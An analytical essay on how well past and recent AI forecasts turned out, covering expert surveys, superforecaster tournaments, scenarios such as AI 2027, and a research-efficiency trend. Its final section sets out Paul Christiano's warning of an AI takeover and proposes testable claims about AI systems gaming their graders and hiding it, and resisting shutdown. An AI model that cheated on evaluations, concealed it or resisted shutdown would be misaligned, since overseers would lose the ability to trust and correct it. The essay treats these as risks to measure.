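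Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Moravec and others were therefore counted on both sides, depending on whether they had given reasons for a given prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

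Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. People working on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The data are sparse, but the groups clearly differ. People who choose to work on general AI are probably more optimistic about it to begin with, so their earlier dates are not necessarily better informed.

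Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of the arguments doesn't depend on that column, and it is more useful here. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes from enough money and hard work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Many forecasters in the collection argued that AI would arrive when computers matched the speed of a brain. That argument treats AI as pure grind, and the forecasters often failed to show that no new insight was needed. The distinction explains the verdicts on trends well. Chip makers increased computer speed through grind, roughly on Moravec's schedule, while the forecasts that also needed a new method came true late or were wrong.

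They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and thought it was probably not imminent. Williams reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 14 years later, in November 2026. If AI systems can produce such ideas when companies spend more on running them, some advances that used to depend on insight will come from steady work, and trends may then be a better guide than they were before 2012.

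Small-scale results look like a less reliable basis for forecasts in older cases. Armstrong and colleagues examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and a colleague wrote that they thought ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language in one summer. They had solved hard problems with simple models before, and these problems looked similar. Armstrong and colleagues think a careful observer in 1955 would have had good reason to believe them.

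The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have seemed much less credible than AI researchers in 1965, since he had no background in the field. He noticed that AI kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he correctly expected ambiguous language to give computers great trouble. But he also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits. Some critics of the Semantic Web later made the same mistake when they correctly identified an obstacle but wrongly thought that no other method would get past it.

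### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

In 2022, two reviews of futurists came to nearly opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports on work that he commissioned from Arb Research, a research firm. Holden Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, and he picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction and not for being right. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions in it. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with the last column added here:

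| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought this record was respectable, since many of the predictions were far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would read documents on their telephone screens. Luu's figures for the futurists on Wikipedia's list were much lower. Among those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best with 10%, followed by Kurzweil with 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku with 3%.

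Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. But counting every ambiguous case against the three writers only lowers their combined score from 44% to 37%, so most of the gap between Luu's and Karnofsky's results must have another source. They scored different people, and they disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave full marks to a statement that computers "may well" serve human creativity, but Luu would not have scored it because it could not turn out false.

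Scorers can disagree about the same prediction. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Its scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions both had found, and were generally harsher.

Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky was answering people who think nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, and a success rate of around 40% on difficult questions is a reasonable answer to them. He has a stake in that answer, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust today. Many of the futurists he reviewed applied one big idea to subjects they knew only superficially, and for his question that matters a great deal even when a prediction happened to come true.

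Karnofsky's average also hides large differences between the three writers. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 clear cases and Heinlein in 1 of 17. A reader of a new forecast doesn't know which of the three its author resembles. Karnofsky found that the three gave little or no reasoning, so their scores can't show which kinds of argument work.

Luu attributes good forecasts to deep knowledge of the subject. He admits that he chose most of his successful examples from memory, so they may have succeeded by luck. The forecasts from 1995 to 2012 suggest that deep knowledge is not enough. Lenat, Berners-Lee and Moravec knew their fields as well as anyone, and each was wrong about at least one important mechanism.

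### How much depends on a few cases

The two best-known successes in the table of verdicts are probably Moravec's forecast about home computers and the advice of Halevy and colleagues to learn from unlabelled text. Without them, forecasts based on trends have no hits on timing, and those based on small-scale results have one hit, one partial hit and one miss on mechanism. These are too few cases to rank the ways of reasoning.

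The lead of destination forecasts over mechanism forecasts is just as fragile. Without Kelly and Lenat, who supplied two of the three destination hits, destination forecasts score 36% and mechanism forecasts 33%.

Whoever assigned the labels knew the outcomes, which makes it easy to put successes in a favoured category. Heylighen and Bollen's forecast is listed under structural analogy, but it could also count as extending a small-scale result, because they had run experiments with 150 nouns and expected the same rules to work on the whole web. Google Flu Trends could too, because its formula had matched past flu seasons before it failed on later ones. With both added, small-scale results have two hits, one partial hit and three misses on mechanism, which is a weak record.

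A small-scale result may be a good guide when only the quantity changes, which could explain why some forecasts succeeded and others failed. Banko and Brill changed only the amount of text and kept the task and the test the same, and the gains continued when others used still more. The noun experiments had volunteers with clear instructions, but the web had competing businesses and readers who clicked for all sorts of reasons. This explanation came after the outcomes were known, so it needs testing on other forecasts. One way would be to remove names and dates from another set of old forecasts, have two people label them separately, and look up the outcomes only afterwards.

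The forecasters weren't independent, so several forecasts could be right or wrong for the same reason. Kelly relied on Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed for intelligence, Heylighen wrote about Goertzel's proposal, and Norvig appears in the table twice, as a critic of the Semantic Web and as Halevy's co-author.

Deep learning is the most important shared reason. All three destination hits, by Kelly, Lenat and Legg, came about because neural networks learned to handle pictures and language. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of n forecasts has the same correlation ρ, together they are worth about

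n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, that is 9/5, or 1.8. The correlation is a guess, but any similar figure makes the calculation of one chance in 32 meaningless.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a forecast by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the forecast would still have held. If neural networks had never got much better than they were in 2011, the forecasts that Kelly, Lenat and Legg got right would have been wrong, and Lucy's agent would probably still be a fantasy. Most of the verdicts on work and reward would stay the same, because website owners' reluctance to write ontologies had nothing to do with neural networks. The verdict on the servers that never cooperated would also stay the same. Moravec's home computer would probably still have arrived, perhaps later, since video games had made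 graphics chips fast before AI companies wanted them.

The arguments about what website owners would and would not do are therefore the strongest evidence of foresight, although they covered a narrow question and gave no dates. The larger studies give some support to using trends to predict the timing of hardware advances, despite Kurzweil's miss. Analogies scored low on mechanism, but that score rests on three forecasts by people who read much the same literature, so it is a reason to be suspicious of such arguments but not to rule them out. The best-supported finding is that forecasts of timing were poor. Only one of the twelve dates was a hit, and it was for the speed of a computer rather than for what a computer would be able to do.

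## Whether the same pattern appears in forecasts made since 2020

Most of the dates in forecasts from 1995 to 2012 were too early, and the developments they were attached to came years late or have not happened. But anyone who sorts old forecasts already knows how they turned out. Forecasts made since 2020 are a fairer test of the pattern because they were not used to identify it, and many give dates, thresholds and probabilities.

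### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 are about AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

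| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. On the Olympiad their Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

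The same people expected green technology to advance faster than it did. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 600,000 tonnes. The actual figure was about 10,000. So the participants were not cautious about technology in general. One possible reason for the difference is that a single company can raise a test score by training a better model, but carbon capture needs many new plants and customers willing to pay.

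Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a forecast of "no change" or "the trend continues". This agrees with Tetlock's finding about political experts. However, many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which makes such simple forecasts more accurate.

Forecasters had also underestimated progress in a smaller contest a year earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark for June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50%.

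Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
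| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The errors go in both directions, and two of the forecasts are almost exact. But these forecasters are not typical of AI researchers, since most were recruited through one organisation's newsletter and social media posts, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected them later, so one-year accuracy does not show whose forecasts for the next twenty years are right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had no clear link to people's views on long-term risks.

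### Forecasts of mathematical results

The largest errors since 2020 concern mathematics. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 when AI would be able to do various things, including 39 specific tasks. About 250 people judged each task. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

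By this method, the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years and to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in 27. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems. AI did both in about three years. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that AI systems had independently made significant contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. OpenAI released its solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

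Such answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. On the question about tasks, people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date twice as far away as those who gave years for fixed probabilities. However, the ninefold gap between three years and 27 in the result for mathematics is too large for wording to explain.

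The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made a similar error much closer to the event. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts made in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI's solution came about a year after the survey.

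The forecast for 2027 is better than it looks, because the question required the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. OpenAI's solution therefore cannot count before autumn 2028. Dan Mayland gives this rule as his reason for forecasting only 2% for 2027 in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. But the rule makes little difference to the forecast for 2040, and the median expert still gave a 40% chance that AI would not have succeeded by then.

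Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's figures. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced his forecast most. Hassabis said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. A rival company produced a solution after about 20 months, so his estimate was far closer than the panel's. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, about nine years after the solution. That question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, but those conditions would hardly add nine years.

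LEAP's forecasts also put progress in programming too late. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 points. That makes the score a rough measure, but GPT-5.2 still reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

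Forecasts for the end of 2026 went out of date even faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

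### Scenarios written year by year

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo did better than the panels on AI's general direction. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, started from the present and worked forwards a year at a time, because authors who begin with an ending tend to arrange events to reach it. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades the claims for the first three years:

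| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct claims in Kokotajlo's scenario fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. These figures are rough, because the grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. They are still impressive for a scenario written the year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo was largely right about the mechanism, as he expected companies to build larger transformers, sell chatbots and combine models into systems that carry out longer tasks.

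The grader found the technical claims more accurate than the social ones, and thought Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* cites the negotiation game Diplomacy, at which he expected AI to beat people in 2025. It did so in late 2022. He also wrote that in 2024, models that made notes to themselves would still tend to wander into gibberish. That September, OpenAI's o1 showed that a company could train a model to reason usefully in long written passages. But he also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come, and "lots of new fabs" (chip factories) by 2024. Only seven opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips.

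In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. According to a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, grades it by comparing the speed of events with the speed it describes. In February, the group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. At 75%, a year's progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The forecast was therefore too early, but so far by months, whereas Lenat's forecast for 2005 was wrong by nearly two decades.

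For the August grading, the group dropped its predictions of mid-2025 test scores, so the rise from 65% does not show that events were catching up with its forecasts. The dropped predictions included one of its worst errors. The group had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%.

Other parts of the scenario were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The group considers the section on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next section was mostly wrong, because China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which the group measured with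 an opinion survey that showed no increase. The group now doubts that the survey was a good measure.

The scenario's claims about labour are the hardest to judge. It predicted that AI would nearly double the speed of AI software research by the end of 2026, but estimates for programming alone vary widely. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, though it thought these figures were too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times in an internal survey. People's own estimates can be badly wrong, as in an early-2025 study whose participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026).

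Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made comparable forecasts in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. He also overestimated AI companies' revenue, which was well behind his figure of about $100 billion a year. The 421 forecasters had underestimated revenue, so the direction of the error depended on who was forecasting.

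### Predictions for the year ahead

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. By July 2026 it had graded 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, with 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. The 2026 edition added two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Predictions in the editions from 2020 onwards produced 26 hits, 11 partial hits and 18 misses, a success rate of 57% if partial hits count as half.

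The authors say most of their misses were about timing, and their examples came true later. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too soon. They also named the wrong company, for example when they expected Apple to lead in AI that runs on people's own devices. Naming the wrong company is an error about labour in the terms used for older forecasts, because someone else did the work.

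Scores also varied by subject. In the July analysis, predictions about what companies would do scored 75% and those about research 63%, but those about hardware scored 44% and those about investment and geopolitics 38% each. The investment and geopolitics figures each rest on only four predictions. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades its own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, but it prints the original wording and a reason for every verdict. It also marks forecasts down when they are only partly right. For example, a predicted backlash against data centres became a campaign issue, but this counts as only a partial hit because the prediction also said the backlash would affect election results.

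### Forecasts that AI would stall

Sceptics have also made forecasts, often without dates. A claim below counts as a hit if it had come true by December 2026.

| Forecast | Part | Stated date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text cannot teach a model that pushing a table moves the objects on it (Yann LeCun, 2022) | Mechanism | Undecidable | Miss |
| Deep learning may be near the point of diminishing returns (Gary Marcus, 2022) | Mechanism | Undecidable | Miss |
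| Hype fades and chatbots grow more slowly in 2024 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Destination | Miss | Miss |
| Investment in humanoid robots trails off within a year (State of AI Report, 2024) | Destination | Miss | Miss |
| Openly available models fade (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Destination | Undecidable | Miss |
| AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems (president of the Clay Institute, 2025) | Timing | Undecidable | Miss |
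| Language models cannot solve such a problem without a new architecture (some LEAP panellists, 2025) | Mechanism | Undecidable | Miss |
| AI agents for everyday errands stay unreliable and little used in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Destination | Hit | Hit |

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, repeated Lenat's mistake. He argued in an interview that even a vastly larger language model would never learn what happens to an object on a moving table, because nobody writes down something so obvious. By 2023 GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations.

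Marcus hedged his claim about diminishing returns with "may". He also complained, correctly, that language models state falsehoods with confidence. They still do so in December 2026, though less often. Both this and Doctorow's complaint that people were too lazy to label their data identified real obstacles, but neither obstacle stopped progress.

The LEAP panellists who doubted language models thought Millennium problems needed a creativity the models lacked, and several suggested combining neural networks with logic. The Riemann proof gives them some support, since it depended on Lean to check every step. But panellists who gave high probabilities had said that improved language models would be enough if they had tools such as Lean and worked with people, which is how Alpöge and Claude produced the proof.

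Scorers can disagree about these verdicts as well. One reader of the grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario thought its forecast of fading hype was completely right. The table may also be unfair to sceptics, because a failed claim that AI could not do something is easier to remember than a correct one. The last row shows that people who expect fast progress in general can make accurate sceptical forecasts about particular products.

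### Whether the typical error has reversed

The recent forecasts show errors in both directions:

| Forecasts | Typical error | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI | Too late | Timing |
| 2022 tournament, green technology | Too early | Timing |
| Grace and colleagues, mathematics | Too late | Timing |
| LEAP, mathematics and programming | Too late | Timing, and some panellists' views on mechanism |
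| 421 forecasters on 2025 | Mixed | Revenue (too low) and public concern (too high) |
| Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario | Too late on abilities, too early on chip factories | Timing, and labour for the factories |
| *AI 2027* | Too early | Timing, and some political and social destinations |
| State of AI Report | Too early | Timing, and labour where it named the wrong company |

Large panels of experts since 2020 have expected gains in test scores and mathematics later than they came, whereas forecasts from 1995 to 2012 usually expected progress too early. Part of this apparent reversal comes from comparing enthusiasts in the earlier period with broad panels in the later one. Lenat, Kelly and Goertzel were enthusiasts who published because they expected something remarkable. The closest modern equivalents to their forecasts are *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's, which have also tended to be early,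 though by much less. The modern panels are more like the Pew and Elon survey of 2009–10, in which Chris Dede also expected progress too late.

Part of the difference between the two periods is real. Many enthusiasts before 2012 gave dates that were decades too early, and nobody then erred as far in the other direction as respondents to the 2023 survey, who expected in 27 years what came in three. The researchers were also slow to change their minds. Their date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared.

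The accuracy of a forecast may depend as much on its subject as on its author. Forecasts that depended on new factories or public concern were usually too early, while forecasts of model scores were more often too late. This would fit the older record, in which household robots came later than Moravec predicted but the home computer he predicted did not. There are exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, more than a year before Kokotajlo expected, and revenue grew much faster than the 421 forecasters expected.

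The earlier forecasts were more accurate about what AI would do than about how it would do it. This pattern is harder to test in forecasts made since 2020, because most surveys ask what AI will do and by when, but not how. Among the predictions about methods that can be scored, people who expected existing methods to keep improving were mostly right, while those who thought these methods could not do a particular task were mostly wrong.

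These results are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the tournament and the panel. Kokotajlo wrote both scenarios, and his co-author Eli Lifland commented on the grading of the first and helped to grade the second. Nearly all the forecasts also depend on the progress of language models. If that progress had stopped in 2023, the panels' forecasts would look much better than those in *AI 2027*.

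### What is different about recent forecasts

The most important difference is that recent forecasters have working systems to test. Heylighen and Bollen had to guess whether a web that learned from its users would ever think, and Lenat how much knowledge would amount to a critical mass. A forecaster in 2025 could test a language model, compare its score with the previous year's and extrapolate. The poor record of mechanisms proposed before 2012 is therefore weak evidence about whether an existing method will do somewhat better next year. It remains relevant when a forecast requires something that no system yet does, such as the step in *AI 2027* from automated programming to superintelligence.

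Short horizons also make the old record less applicable, because they leave less time for a forecast to go wrong. The good results for 2025 came from forecasts for the next 12 months, so they should not be compared with Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, which he made two decades earlier. Even within Kokotajlo's scenario, accuracy fell noticeably in three years.

Stating probabilities makes forecasts easier to score but not more accurate. The superforecasters gave a precise 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal, and this was a very bad forecast. Probabilities do let us judge people who were unsure, such as Mayland, more fairly. That is a reason to trust the scoring more, but not to disregard how older forecasts turned out.

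Some forecasters now work at the companies that build the systems, as Hassabis does. They may know about results that outsiders have not seen, and they help decide what their companies attempt. They also gain if investors and recruits expect rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about superintelligence. On the Millennium problems, the insider's forecast was closer, but one success cannot show that insiders are right about a much larger claim.

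Lenat, who ran Cycorp, and Goertzel, who ran Webmind, also knew their own systems better than any outsider did. Even so, their record is a reason for caution when a company's head forecasts what its next system will do, especially if outsiders cannot test the current one.

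## How to examine a current AI forecast

Readers can use the eight questions below to check a current forecast for the mistakes that spoiled earlier ones, although nobody can grade it before its date. The questions work best on the forecaster's own words, because headlines and summaries often change a claim.

| Question | An earlier error it would have caught |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly will exist? | A newspaper put "artificial consciousness" in the headline of an article in which Kelly never mentioned it |
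| 2. What will produce it, and has that worked on a small scale? | Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself once it was big enough, which no program of that kind had done |
| 3. What does the forecast extrapolate, and how far beyond the data? | Heylighen and Bollen went from 150 nouns to the whole web |
| 4. Who has to do what, and do they gain by it? | Berners-Lee and colleagues needed website owners to write definitions and rules for little reward |
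| 5. Could the same thing arrive by another route? | Critics in 2010 saw that nobody could write rules for all of language, and concluded that machines would never understand it |
| 6. What would settle the claim, and when? | Kurzweil and his critics disagreed about whether three-dimensional chips were in "common" use |
| 7. What does the baseline say? | Gartner expected markup on 80% of websites by 2012, when a forecast of zero would have been closer |
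| 8. What does the forecaster stand to gain? | Goertzel expected human-level AI from a company that he was raising money for |

The order of the questions matters because a reader can't choose a baseline or decide what would settle the claim without first knowing what the forecast says will exist. The forecaster's interests come last because they are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, not evidence that the forecast is wrong. A bad answer to one question tends to weaken only part of a forecast. For example, if nobody gains by doing the necessary work, the proposed mechanism will probably fail, but the machine may still be built another way.

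### A trend in research efficiency

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model worked on a research problem with 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip. It described an experiment, a second AI model (the same one every time) wrote and ran the code, and the first model then decided what to try next. One sample problem is to pick the best 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion.

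At least two human experts attempted each of the eight problems under the same conditions, and the best attempt set the standard. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3.

Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. At the faster rate, a year would bring a rise of

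2^(12/3) = 2⁴ = 16 times.

A model with sixteen times Opus 5.5's multiplier would need little more than an hour of computing to match the expert's 40. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which Jaffe and Sherburn put between 1.7 and 5.0 months with 95% confidence:

| Doubling time | Rise in a year | Multiplier a year after Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 133 times | 307 |
| 3.0 months | 16 times | 37 |
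| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 12 |
| 14.0 months (the earlier rate) | 1.8 times | 4.2 |

The trend describes a score on eight problems, which is much less than the speed of AI research as a whole. It also covers at most ten months, in which the score rose about eightfold, so extending it by a year goes further than the data do. The estimate does not depend on one or two exceptional models, since leaving out the two newest still gives a doubling time of about 3 months. But for experiments at AI companies to become sixteen times as efficient in a year, all of the following would have to hold:

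1. The trend continues for longer than it has lasted so far.
2. Models can keep improving by tuning and combining known methods, or they start to invent new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented component in 540 of the models' submissions. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the eight problems may not have called for one.
3. Models get better at choosing which problems to study, which TasteVal does not measure. On a different test, which asks for the better of two proposals for AI safety research, Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the answer key 77% of the time. Its model Fable 5 managed 60%, where guessing would get 50%.
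4. The results carry over from one chip to the huge numbers that companies use, and from problems with a clear score to problems without one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four problems, the multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance.
5. Companies let AI models direct their experiments. They have a good reason to, since an average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

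The same experiments also measured the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used. That quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the expert's. The newest models therefore reach a good result much sooner than older ones, but the result is not vastly better. Anyone who quotes the three-month figure should also quote the 14.6-month figure.

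METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial check on the trend. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that AI capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This supports some acceleration, but it concerns general capability and cannot confirm a three-month doubling in the choice of experiments. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

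Cotra (2026) goes much further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the same evidence more carefully by making two separate forecasts. He now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before. But he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

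Jaffe and Sherburn, too, are careful to call results like theirs "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Three members of that project, including Daniel Kokotajlo, helped to design TasteVal, and a fast trend would make their own forecasts look better. That incentive would matter less if other researchers could repeat the test, but they can't, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that models cannot train on them.

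If the best model released by the end of September 2027 has a multiplier of at least 12, the fast trend will have roughly held. If the multiplier is below 5, the old rate would have been the better forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such abilities are getting harder to measure, which is a reason to set these thresholds now.

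### A warning of an AI takeover

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

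"High" is too vague to score, but Christiano also gave numbers, each with its own condition:

- The risk over three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.
- The risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as he said in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. At full speed and without precautions that slow development, it is significantly higher.
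- There is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

These numbers are consistent. A 50% risk spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year. But a headline that quotes only one of the numbers, without its condition, can easily misrepresent him. If governments do slow AI development, the 50% forecast can't be tested.

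Scoring the takeover itself is hard, even at full speed. If none has happened by November 2029, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a forecast of 2% gets 0.0004, but one outcome can't show that 50% was too high. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody able to publish the score, so any published score will probably count against the 50% forecast. People might not even agree that a takeover was under way. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a person on the street could not tell whether AI, a government or a technology company was to blame.

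A better approach is to score the steps in his argument. The thresholds below are illustrative, and Christiano might choose others.

| What Christiano said | A claim that events could settle | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may arrive within a year | One AI system outperforms leading specialists on at least 90 of 100 varied computer-based jobs, which independent testers choose beforehand | 16 November 2027 |
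| AI systems learn to game the way people grade them | In a government institute's tests, the newest models from two leading companies cheat and then hide it in at least 1% of tasks | 16 November 2027 |
| AI companies' security is too weak to prevent theft | A company or government confirms that outsiders have copied a leading AI model | 16 November 2027 |
| Nobody could stop the AI systems | A government or AI company tries for 30 days to shut down an AI system and fails | 9 November 2029 |

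Some of these claims could turn out true and others false. If AI systems became superhuman by 2027 but still obeyed every order to shut down in 2029, Christiano would have been right about their abilities and wrong, so far, about the danger. If they were still cheating and hiding it, his explanation of the danger would remain plausible.

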